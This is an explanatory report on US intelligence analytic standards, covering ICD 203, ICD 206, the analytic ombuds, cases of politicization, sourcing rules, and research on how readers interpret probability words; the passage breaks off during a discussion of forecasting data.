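# US Intelligence Analytic Standards and the Analytic Ombuds: How They Work, Whether They Restrain Politicization, and What Could Be Audited in AI Systems

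## Why US intelligence analysis has written standards

Intelligence Community Directive 203, "Analytic Standards" (ICD 203), sets the rules for the reports that US intelligence agencies write for policymakers. Its legal basis is a 2004 act of Congress. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), whose office (ODNI) coordinates those agencies, first issued it in 2007 and rewrote it in 2015. It applies to the whole Intelligence Community (IC), which consists of 18 agencies and offices, from the CIA to Coast Guard Intelligence. Its rules cover how a report handles sources, uncertainty, assumptions and competing explanations. It also requires the agencies to grade finished reports against those rules, and it defines the job of the analytic ombuds, an official to whom analysts can bring concerns about bias or political pressure.

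### The analyst and the reader

Collectors obtain intercepted calls, agents' reports and satellite images. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026), by a former CIA analyst and White House briefer, describes the analyst's job as combining this material with what the government already knows, working out what is happening and what will probably happen next, and giving the result to someone with the power to act. Analysts do not recommend policy. The finished report or briefing is called an "analytic product", and the officials who receive it are "customers". The most senior product is the President's Daily Brief.

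People who read intelligence analysis can seldom check it. A cabinet secretary who reads that a foreign government will probably test a missile sees that judgment and perhaps a line about the sources. The secretary does not see the intercept, the two reports that pointed the other way, or the earlier draft that had "possibly" instead of "probably". Secrecy rules put much of the evidence out of reach, and busy readers have little time to examine the rest. If someone changed the conclusion before publication, readers could not tell from the text.

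Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005, a general sat down at her laptop, cut "minimal progress" to "progress", and deleted a graph of rising attacks. He was due to speak to the president within the hour and told her to print the result, which she did. The story rests on her recollection alone, but it shows how a few deletions can distort analysis without adding anything false. The president had no way of knowing that the graph had existed.

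Policymakers who read intelligence analysis can also influence it, since they are often the analysts' bosses. The political scientist Richard Betts explains in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* that practically every intelligence agency except the CIA belongs to a policy department such as Defense, State or Treasury, where analysts can damage their careers by contradicting the department's position. CIA analysts traditionally ran no such risk, but Betts thinks they have now lost that protection.

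### What counts as politicization

Politicization is the shaping of analysis to suit a policy or political preference. Softening a judgment to protect a general's war plan counts, just as softening it to help a candidate does. A manager who sends back a draft because the evidence is thin is not politicizing it, and neither is a president who reads an assessment and disbelieves it. An accusation of politicization is weak evidence on its own because, as Betts has long observed, analysts and policymakers tend to accuse each other of it whenever they dislike the other side's conclusions.

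Most people think of politicization as pressure from above. Curlee's example of an outright demand is the 1967 dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam, in which General William Westmoreland cut the estimate of enemy strength to show progress, despite objections from the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The Tet Offensive revealed the enemy's true strength some months later. She thinks such open demands are easy to recognise and perhaps rare. More often, leaders signal the answer they want through repeated requests, the questions they choose, and whom they agree to meet. She includes the 1970s estimates of the Soviet strategic arsenal in this category because the Nixon and Ford administrations pressed for harsher judgments without ever ordering them. This indirect pressure is very hard to prove, partly because analysts who give in can believe that the argument persuaded them.

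Analysts can also slant their work without being pressured. A list by the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, summarised in War on the Rocks, opens with analysts who deliberately alter assessments to support a policy outcome. They may instead slant them against a policy they dislike, which is what administrations that distrust their agencies usually allege. A remedy that only shields analysts from their bosses would not stop them from slanting their work by choice.

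Self-censorship falls between the two. Lowenthal's list includes analysts who, after repeated hostile reactions to their conclusions, change later reports to avoid more. Self-censorship is also central to the findings of a RAND Corporation study on trust in the intelligence community. As quoted in The Intercept (2024), the study concluded that policymakers most often introduce bias by wanting to minimise the appearance of dissent, while the IC "tends to introduce bias through self-censorship". RAND drew on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former officials, some of them anonymous, which is enough to show that insiders recognise the pattern but far too few to show how common it is. Curlee argues that dismissals and the loss of security clearances now cause the same self-censorship across a whole workforce, because analysts who have seen a colleague lose a livelihood over a conclusion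 will change their reports without being told to.

The general in Baghdad practised omission. Policymakers omit information when they pick the one assessment that suits them and withhold the dissents, and analysts do so when they leave out an awkward report or never write an awkward paper. Each sentence that remains may be true. A reader can sometimes catch a slant by noticing that the argument is too weak to support the conclusion, but cannot tell from the text that a warning is missing.

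A written rule for reports works best against faults visible in the report, such as an unexplained source or an alternative nobody considered. Evidence of orders, fear and papers that were never written is mostly found in meetings and in what analysts know about their own drafts. So Congress provided for both a reviewer of documents and a person who would listen to analysts.

### The 2004 Act

Politicization was already an old concern. Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, had addressed CIA staff about it in March 1992 in *Guarding Against Politicization* (Gates, 1992). Two intelligence failures led Congress to act: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. In both cases, investigators found that analysts had relied on poor or thin evidence, left their assumptions unexamined and not seriously considered other explanations.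 The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, and Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons reported in March 2005, too late to inform the Act but early enough to inform the directive.

Analysis was a small part of the bill. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Report 108-359* (2004), the bill's main purpose was to turn a Cold War structure into an integrated enterprise to counter terrorism and other threats. The lasting result was the post of DNI. Two short sections of the Act concern the integrity of analysis.

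Section 1019 requires the DNI to make some person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and sound in its tradecraft (the trade's word for method). The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity*, keeps the reviewer apart from the work under review: whoever holds the job may oversee analysis in general but may take no part in producing a particular report. The holder must choose topics every year and review reports on them in detail. Each review should ask

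- whether the report used all the available sources,
- whether it described their quality and reliability properly,
- whether it expressed uncertainty or confidence properly,
- whether it kept evidence apart from assumptions and judgments, and
- whether it included alternative analyses where appropriate.

The verbs vary in force. The reviews themselves are compulsory ("shall"), their contents are guidance ("should"), and drawing lessons from them is optional ("may").

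Under Section 1020, the DNI must name an individual within ODNI who is available to analysts to counsel, arbitrate, make recommendations and, as appropriate, open inquiries into "real or perceived" problems of tradecraft, politicization, bias or lost objectivity. This is the origin of the analytic ombuds. Congress wrote the section only for analysts inside ODNI, a small fraction of the IC, and the DNI's directive later made the ombuds available to analysts in the rest of the IC. The section does not protect the ombuds from dismissal or give the ombuds power to make anyone comply.

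The original section 1019 required the DNI to send the intelligence committees a written report on the reviews every year. Congress replaced the report with a briefing in 2019 and eliminated the briefing in December 2025. The 2025 law also revised the training rules and made an annual survey of analytic objectivity compulsory (U.S. Congress, 2025). Under a separate 2022 law that expires in December 2027, Congress still receives a yearly account of complaints made to the ombuds offices, including a list of the reports that drew complaints.

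### ICD 203 from 2007 to 2026

The DNI's office set out the details. A 2006 memorandum described the ombuds's role. A "capstone" directive of January 2007 required analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations, as the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that collects government documents, reported at the time. ICD 203 followed on 21 June 2007 under DNI Mike McConnell.

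The first deputy DNI for analysis, who was the first official to apply the rules, saw training and core values as the main instrument rather than the rules themselves. In The American Interest (2013), he recalled emphasizing both heavily and called this a more important safeguard than the structure of the system. He also valued the structure, arguing that with so many separate agencies offering second opinions, anyone who wanted to hijack the process would have to hijack several of them at once. Having separate agencies protects well against a rogue office or a single overbearing manager, but less well against pressure from a DNI or a president, who sits above all of them.

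DNI James Clapper signed the present version on 2 January 2015, replacing both the 2007 directive and the memorandum on the ombuds. The new version also removed intent from the central rule. Under the 2007 wording, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, analysts and managers should provide assessments not "distorted or altered with the intent of supporting or advocating a particular policy". Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analytic judgments "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy". An analyst who is swayed by a policy preference without noticing it has arguably kept the first rule but has certainly broken the second. The newer rule better describes how bias works, but it is harder to enforce because nobody can directly observe a preference's influence on a judgment.

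Two technical amendments followed. One made the ODNI ombuds the head of a network of ombuds across the IC. Its cover sheet is dated 21 January 2022 but cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022, so the date must be wrong and the amendment must have come after the memorandum. The other requires agency heads to make sure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. Its cover sheet is undated, but the amendment probably belongs to June 2023, when the DNI revised and reapproved the standards and the 180 days that the 2022 law gave agencies to create such training ran out. ICD 203 has not been replaced since. It was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026 and on the Federation of American Scientists' list in July 2026.

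### The standards themselves

The directive has five analytic standards:

1. Objective: analysts know their own assumptions, weigh contrary information and use methods that reveal and reduce bias.
2. Independent of political consideration: no audience, agenda or policy view shapes the assessment.
3. Timely: the product reaches customers while they can still act on it.
4. Based on all available sources: analysts use all the relevant information and address critical gaps.
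5. Tradecraft: the product follows the nine tradecraft standards.

Those nine ask a product to

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its major judgments;
3. distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments;
4. assess plausible alternatives;
5. be relevant to customers and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically, with the main message up front;
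7. explain how its judgments have changed or why they have not;
8. make accurate judgments, including difficult ones;
9. use visual information where it helps.

All five analytic standards come from section 1019, as do the first four tradecraft standards, which follow the Act's order. The DNI added the other five tradecraft standards. A future DNI could therefore drop one of those five, such as the duty to explain changed judgments, without any change to the statute, whereas the duty to describe sources has at least some basis in law. Under the eighth standard, products should present every judgment useful to customers and should not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule against self-censorship, but it covers only products, so it does not apply to a paper that an analyst never wrote or a director never released. Curlee similarly complains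 that the tradecraft rules bind analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work.

### Relevance against independence

The fifth tradecraft standard, customer relevance, is in tension with the second analytic standard, independence from political consideration. To be relevant, an analyst must know what the customer is working on. The timeliness rule goes further and makes analytic offices responsible for following customers' activities and schedules. An analyst who knows a policymaker's plans that well will usually also know which answer the policymaker hopes for.

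American analysts have argued for more than seventy years about how close they should be to policymakers. According to Curlee, Sherman Kent, the founder of modern US analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance to protect their objectivity, while Gates warned decades later that analysis detached from policymakers' questions would go unread. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief leans towards Gates's view. It complains that relevance is fifth of the nine standards in ICD 203, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so some readers may conclude that it is not a primary concern. That placement proves little, since the directive does not rank its standards. The article is more convincing when it adds that relevance and speed somewhat reduce rigour and completeness, and that managers have to balance them. ICD 203 offers little guidance on that balance beyond an instruction to apply the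 standards in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources, timetable and customers.

One way to reconcile the two demands is to let the customer choose the question and the analyst the answer. This is consistent with Betts's view that much of the value of intelligence lies in telling leaders what they do not want to hear, since an unwelcome answer to a leader's own question is still highly relevant. In early 2025 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, the IC's senior analytic body, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request, writes that its wording nearly matched the legal test for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The council answered that the gang had not come at the Venezuelan government's direction. The analysts kept control of the answer in that case, but the arrangement is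 fragile because leaders also apply pressure, without giving an order, by choosing the questions and asking them again when the answer disappoints.

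## Describing sources and separating evidence from judgment

Analysts who control their own conclusions must still show readers what those conclusions are based on. The first tradecraft standard requires them to describe their sources, and the third requires them to separate evidence from their assumptions and judgments. Each standard is weak without the other, since describing a source carefully does little good if the next sentence treats the source's claim as fact.

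### From a sentence back to its source

ICD 203 leaves most of the detail about sources to a companion directive, ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. ICD 206 applies to the types of product that agencies list as relying mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. Analysts must add a numbered endnote in these products whenever the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on one.

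A reader who doubts a sentence can follow its number to an endnote that gives the originator of the information, the date, the page if there is one, and a unique document identifier. A reader with the right clearance can then retrieve the report and find the passage. Analysts should cite the most original source they can use, rather than another analyst's summary of it. This makes it easier to notice when two apparently separate reports repeat the same informant. ODNI's *Source Citations*, a technical specification, defines a machine-readable format for the endnotes, partly so that collectors can see how often analysts use their material.

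Retrieving a report does not tell the reader whether to believe it. ICD 206 therefore also requires a "source descriptor", a short account of what affects the source's quality. It can cover

- access: whether the source was in a position to know;
- motivation and bias: what the source might gain by saying this;
- validation: what anyone has done to check the source;
- age: when the information dates from and whether it still holds;
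- denial and deception: whether the other side may have hidden something, or staged it for collectors to find.

The directive's list also includes expertise, completeness and the technical details of collection. These are only examples, so an analyst could describe an informant's excellent access, leave out the informant's grudge, and still have supplied a descriptor. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, however, analysts must take the descriptor from the source report and must flag and justify any substantial change, such as replacing "a source with indirect access" with "a reliable source". For most public material, analysts may write their own descriptors. A newer supplement sets out how to cite and describe public, commercial and open-source information. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that ODNI issued it because such material had grown so fast.

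A "source summary statement" assesses a product's sources as a group. It should cover their collective strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and where they support or contradict one another. For readers who skip the endnotes, it is probably the most useful sourcing information in the product. Yet the directive requires endnotes and only "strongly encourages" the summary statement. Some in the IC apparently don't want it. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), the record of an ODNI-sponsored conference, notes disagreement over whether products should include such a section.

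Readers and reviewers also cannot always trace a judgment to its sources. If an analyst relies on a phone call or a chat session, the agency generally has to keep a record for only one year. For a product whose judgments cover a stated period, it must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days, but the reader may have acted on it by then. Versions for the public carry no sourcing information. Australian delegates at the 2020 conference said that their finished products do not necessarily show all the background work either, but that reviewers can audit the process and the digital material behind them for years.

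### Evidence, assumptions and judgments

ICD 203 defines an assumption as a supposition "used to frame or support an argument", and a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. Leaving out an attribution can present a judgment as if it were evidence. "An official said that the president had approved the plan" reports evidence. Shortening this to "The president has approved the plan" adds the judgment that the official was right, and a reader who sees only the shorter version cannot tell that anyone made that judgment.

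Analysts cannot work without assumptions, but under the directive they should state an assumption when it is the linchpin of an argument, meaning that the judgment fails if the assumption is false, or when it bridges a key gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are developments that would change the judgment if someone detected them. An indicator has to be observable to be useful, so "a change in the president's intentions" is a poor one even though it would alter a forecast.

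Analysts can only state the assumptions they notice, which is a weakness of the standard. They are least likely to write down an assumption that everyone in the office shares, and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons showed how much damage such assumptions can do.

### One paragraph, written twice

Suppose that an analyst is writing about Karvia, an invented country on an invented strait. This version breaks both standards:

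> Karvia is preparing to close the Dern Strait to foreign tankers and will do so in October, once its grain imports have arrived. Reliable reporting confirms that the navy has moved sea mines to Port Dern and that the president has approved the plan.

Here is the same assessment rewritten to meet them, leaving out the endnotes:

> Karvia is probably preparing to close the Dern Strait to foreign tankers, and would probably wait until its grain imports have arrived in October. Satellite images from 3 September show about 40 crates at the Port Dern naval depot, the size the navy uses for sea mines. The images do not show the contents, and Karvia, which knows that satellites pass over the depot, could have put empty crates there. In July an official in the transport ministry told us that the president had approved a closure. The official heard this from a colleague, has reported accurately on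 shipping but had never before reported on the president's decisions, and wants our help to emigrate. We rely mainly on the images because the official's account, though consistent with them, is old and second-hand. We have no reporting on timing. We assume the crates hold mines; if they do not, we have little evidence of preparations. We also assume the president will not cut off the country's own grain; if that is wrong, a closure could come at any time. Minelayers taking the crates aboard would make us more confident in our judgment, and grain ships diverting to other ports would suggest an earlier date.

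The revision drops "reliable reporting confirms" because the phrase merged two very different sources and implied that they had settled the matter. Each source now has its own descriptor, which covers the date, the limits of what a camera can see and the possibility of deception for the images, and access, track record and motive for the official. The sentence beginning "Our judgment rests mainly on the images" is a short source summary statement, included so that readers don't count the official as a second full confirmation.

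The other changes come from the third standard. Nobody had seen any mines. The analyst had seen crates and inferred the rest, so the new version reports the crates as evidence and presents the mines as an assumption that bridges a gap. The president's approval is now something the official said. The October date had looked like reporting, but it came entirely from the analyst's belief about grain, which is the linchpin of the forecast on timing. The rewrite states that belief, explains what follows if it is false, and ends with two indicators that a satellite or a port agent could detect. ("Probably" replaces a flat prediction under the separate rules on likelihood terms.)

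The new paragraph is more than four times as long as the old one, which is a real drawback for a reader with ten minutes. Moving the official's descriptor to an endnote would save space, but ICD 206 recommends keeping it in the text when the text cites the source directly. The analyst's main conclusion has barely changed, but a cabinet secretary can now see that it depends on the contents of 40 crates.

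### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer with no clearance could fault the first version because nothing in it supports the October date and "reliable reporting" does not describe a source. The reviewer could also confirm that the second version describes each source, marks its assumptions and gives their consequences, but could not tell from the text alone whether the official exists.

A reviewer with access to the cited reports can check in the July report whether the official said that the president had "approved" a closure or only "discussed" one. The reviewer can also compare the descriptor with the original, count the crates, and find out whether the official's colleague is the source of another report in the endnotes. These straightforward document comparisons show whether the analyst represented the sources fairly, but they don't establish whether the official told the truth.

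Now suppose the analyst also had images from each of the three previous Septembers, showing similar crates arriving at Port Dern before the navy's annual exercise and leaving afterwards. The case for a closure would be much weaker. If the analyst left those images out, every sentence in the rewritten paragraph would still be true, every endnote would still lead to a real report, and both kinds of reviewer would pass it.

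The omission would break ODNI's rule on using all available sources and the sixth tradecraft standard, under which a product should acknowledge significant contrary information. But ICD 206 makes the omission a little harder to detect. Under that directive, analysts should avoid exhaustive lists of sources and may not add optional references solely to show how widely they searched. This helps busy readers, but it leaves no record in the product of what the analyst read and set aside. To find the missing images, a reviewer would have to repeat the search or talk to someone who knew about them.

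### Selection at Central Command

The best public evidence on this kind of slanting comes from US Central Command, the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East. In 2015 two complainants alleged that its senior intelligence officials were making the campaign against the Islamic State look more successful than it was. The Defense Department's inspector general took sworn testimony from 120 witnesses and published the findings in *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017).

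The investigators drew a random sample of 140 products from 1,301 and found 3,442 drafts of them. For 137 products they could compare the first version with the last. Reviewers had changed the substance of 67, and in 32 the edits affected how well one side seemed to be doing. Thirty edits made the Islamic State look weaker and 15 made it look stronger, which fits the complaint, but the difference was not statistically significant by the investigators' threshold. In overall tone, however, nine products showed the Islamic State doing better in the last version than in the first and five showed it doing worse, a difference that was significant. Edits about the Iraqi forces split almost evenly.

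The inspector general concluded that nobody had distorted intelligence systematically or intentionally. That is a reasonable reading of the drafts, but drafts are limited evidence. The investigators could establish who had made the edits, or at what level, in only 9 of the 32 products, and could find the reason for them in only one. Comparing drafts also cannot reveal what analysts left out from the start, and the interviews suggested that some had stopped submitting assessments they expected to clash with their leaders' view.

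Caution among senior leaders also affected which intelligence was included. Major General Steven Grove, the director of intelligence, preferred high-confidence reporting and gave great weight to officers on the ground. As a result, products sometimes omitted intelligence those officers had not confirmed instead of including it with a caveat. Grove's deputy told an analyst never to comment on certain actions by Iraqi forces without confirmation from the forward headquarters, and later softened "never" to "very seldom". Almost half of the analysts who gave investigators an opinion believed the intelligence was being skewed in some way, for instance by a higher burden of proof for bad news or a demand for additional sources.

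If they were right about the burden of proof, the sourcing rules can produce a slant. Asking for a second source is good tradecraft in any single case, but a manager who asks only when the news is bad will publish well-sourced products that are, taken together, too optimistic. One of the complainants alleged much the same thing, that leaders were using tradecraft to push assessments towards an outcome they had already chosen. Testing the allegation would mean comparing how much proof managers demanded for good and bad news across many products, including the items they rejected.

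A House Joint Task Force had already reached the harsher interim finding that management changes from mid-2014 led to products inconsistent with the judgments of many senior career analysts. Both findings could be correct, since managers can overrule experienced analysts without meaning to mislead anyone.

### How well products meet the two standards

There seems to be no published figure for how often products describe their sources properly or separate evidence from judgment, although the government collects the data. ODNI grades a random sample of products every year on every tradecraft standard except accuracy, according to Riehle's *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025). Riehle, who used to manage such evaluations at the Defense Department, cites a senior official's 2010 statement that the Defense Intelligence Agency's products were steadily improving against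 the standards, but gives no scores for individual standards.

Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, also writes that the standards have "steadily improved" analytic rigour. He supports this with a 2011 article. Elsewhere he cites an ODNI briefing on its reviews, but the briefing is on an internal government network. He also describes more promising data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, where editors labelled their edits with the tradecraft standard each one served. Counts of these labels could show how often drafts fall short on sources or assumptions, but Bishop does not publish them.

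*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) is a study from outside government in which 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly adapted version of ODNI's criteria. Agreement between individual graders ranged from poor to fair across the criteria, including those for describing sources and separating evidence from judgment. This is a reason to distrust any single grader's verdict on either standard, but it does not show how well real intelligence products meet them. The problems were self-contained, so no grader had to follow a citation back to a classified report.

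The DoD inspector general examined the standards again in *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023), which covered the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and Cyber Command. All four had programmes for applying ICD 203, but during the pandemic newly hired analysts at the three service centres were not trained in the tradecraft standards. The public version withholds the contents of its table of product reviews.

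## Stating likelihood and confidence

Under ICD 203, the statement in the rewritten Karvia paragraph that the country is "probably" preparing to close the strait means that the likelihood is between 55% and 80%. The directive's second tradecraft standard ties such words to ranges of probability and calls for analysts to explain separately how good a basis they have for the judgment.

### From "serious possibility" to seven bands

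In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

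Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart. They first listed 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second version started from the numbers and had five steps, such as "probable" for 75%, give or take about 12 points. Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate at all, and did not want anyone to strengthen it with words like "serious". Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought the chart gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's survey from the same period, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

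ICD 203 now makes a longer version of Kent's chart compulsory:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 01–05% | almost no chance | remote |
| 05–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
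| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

A product that expresses likelihood must use one of the two sets of terms. ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the sets, and a product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale leaves out 0% and 100%, so it has no term for certainty. Neighbouring bands share an edge, so an 80% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The bands range in width from 4 percentage points at the ends to 25 for "likely" and "unlikely".

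### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how strong the basis is for the analyst's judgment about it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a fair coin. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% and have high confidence in that figure. Someone handed a bent coin might also say 50%, but only because they didn't know which way it was biased. Ten tosses would barely change the first estimate but could change the second a great deal. Confidence is useful to a policymaker because a low-confidence judgment is more likely to change when new reporting arrives, so it may be worth waiting for that reporting.

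Under the directive, analysts may base their confidence in a judgment on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The directive gives "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level, but it has no table of levels and does not define high, moderate or low, so two offices could apply different thresholds and both comply.

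The directive prohibits putting a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence. A reader could take "We have low confidence that Karvia will probably close the strait in October" to mean that an October closure is improbable, or that it is probable but the evidence is poor. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "Karvia will probably close the strait in October. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have no reporting on timing."

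The confusion is natural because people use "confident" to mean "likely" in everyday speech. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives the example of a fan who is highly confident that New England will win the Super Bowl. Analysts seem to do this too. Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments in the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election used confidence levels but no likelihood terms, even though those terms were printed in the same document. The rule against combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence doesn't prevent a product from leaving one of them out.

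### What a misread word costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman and colleagues, the Chiefs' report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Researchers measure such errors with the squared-error score, also known as the Brier score. To score a forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and square the result. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is *q* and the reader believes *r*, the reader's expected score is

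*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *r*)²

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability. The second is the penalty for believing a wrong probability.

Suppose the true probability is 0.80, the analyst writes "likely", and the reader takes that to mean 0.55. Both numbers are within the official band. The reader's expected score is 0.16 + (0.80 − 0.55)² = 0.16 + 0.0625 = 0.2225. Using the true probability would have given an expected score of 0.16, which is 0.09 better than always forecasting 50%, and the misreading loses more than two-thirds of that improvement. It could also change a decision, since an official who would reroute tankers only if the risk exceeded 70% would not reroute them after reading "likely" as 0.55.

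The vagueness grows when a reader combines judgments. If two independent events are each "likely", the chance that both happen is between about 0.30 (0.55 × 0.55) and 0.64 (0.80 × 0.80), a range that overlaps the "unlikely", "roughly even chance" and "likely" bands. With three such events, the range is about 0.17 to 0.51, so a plan that needs three likely things to go right could be very unlikely to succeed. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, asked people to average and multiply sets of four probabilities. People given numbers were more accurate than people given words.

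### How readers interpret the words

The directive's ranges help only if readers know them. David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from the reports of the UN's climate panel, which uses a similar scale. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. In one experiment, readers' best estimates fell in the official range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with access to a table, and 30% when the numbers were in the sentence itself. In another, people clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight. Overlap between the panel's categories may explain some of the poor scores, since "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes "very likely".

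Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with ICD 203, whose bands barely overlap. They showed each of 924 members of the public eight statements from published US intelligence reports. Some saw only the words, some could click through to the directive's table, some could hover over a term to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets in the sentence. Everyone gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writer had meant. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official band by the total span of the two. A reader who took "very unlikely" as 1–15%, against the official 5–20%, shared 10 points out of 19 and scored 53%.

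Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this measure too harsh. A reader who took "likely" as 60–75% would score only 60%, despite being entirely inside the band. They reanalysed the data by asking what share of the reader's range was inside the official one. The results were:

| What readers had | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's measure | Best estimate inside the band |
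|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in the sentence | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The choice of measure affects how bad the problem looks but hardly changes the comparison between formats. Access to a table helps a little, and numbers in the sentence help much more. The table's effect is probably small because fewer than half of those offered it opened it, and those who did consulted it for about two of the eight statements.

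More than half of the participants were Australian and only 3% were American, so the results may not apply to US officials. A cabinet secretary who sees these terms every morning might also learn them. But experience may not be enough. Wintle and colleagues also cite research in which weather forecasters, who are trained to tie particular phrases to particular numbers, still varied widely in how they translated the phrases from one context to another.

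Replacing probability words with numeric ranges seems to do no harm. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada a fictional forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians, using NATO's five-band scale. Readers understood the intended probability better from a range such as "60%–90%" than from a word. Adding the word to the range didn't improve their understanding further.

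Verbal terms may mislead readers even when a number accompanies them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study comparing "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" came first, readers tended to associate the phrase with outcomes at the end of the range or beyond it, including ones that would never happen. This tendency disappeared when the number came first.

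Probability words can also imply advice, which is awkward for analysts because they do not recommend policy. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that such words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the opposite. For example, "there is some chance the raid will work" sounds like encouragement and "it is doubtful the raid will work" sounds like a warning, even if the speaker has the same odds in mind.

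### Room for slant

A wide band also makes it easier for an analyst to slant a judgment to please someone. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 500 people told another 500 the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Half of the senders could choose between a number and a phrase. When their pay depended on the receiver guessing accurately, they chose the phrase 14% of the time. When it depended on pushing the guess up or down, that share rose by 25 percentage points. In a second experiment, in which academics reported research findings to government policymakers, it rose by 29 points. Senders who preferred words also slanted them more than they slanted numbers, and receivers who knew about the incentive did not discount the message enough.

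The phrases in that experiment had no official meanings, so the senders who used them had more freedom than ICD 203 allows. But the other senders chose between an exact number and a range ten points wide, and an incentive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. The directive's "likely" covers a range two and a half times as wide. Thaler and colleagues think people like imprecise messages because they can slant them without telling an outright lie.

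Suppose an analyst privately puts the chance of a Karvian closure at 57% and knows that the secretary's staff want an alarming paper. The directive allows the analyst to call this "likely". Readers tested by Wintle and colleagues took "likely" to mean about 74% on average, so the analyst could raise the apparent risk by some 17 points and a reviewer would find nothing wrong. If the analyst had to give a number, raising it to 74% would mean recording a figure the analyst did not believe.

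### What seven bands throw away

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by using bands instead of exact percentages. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The data set contains 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band and compared the squared-error scores before and after rounding.

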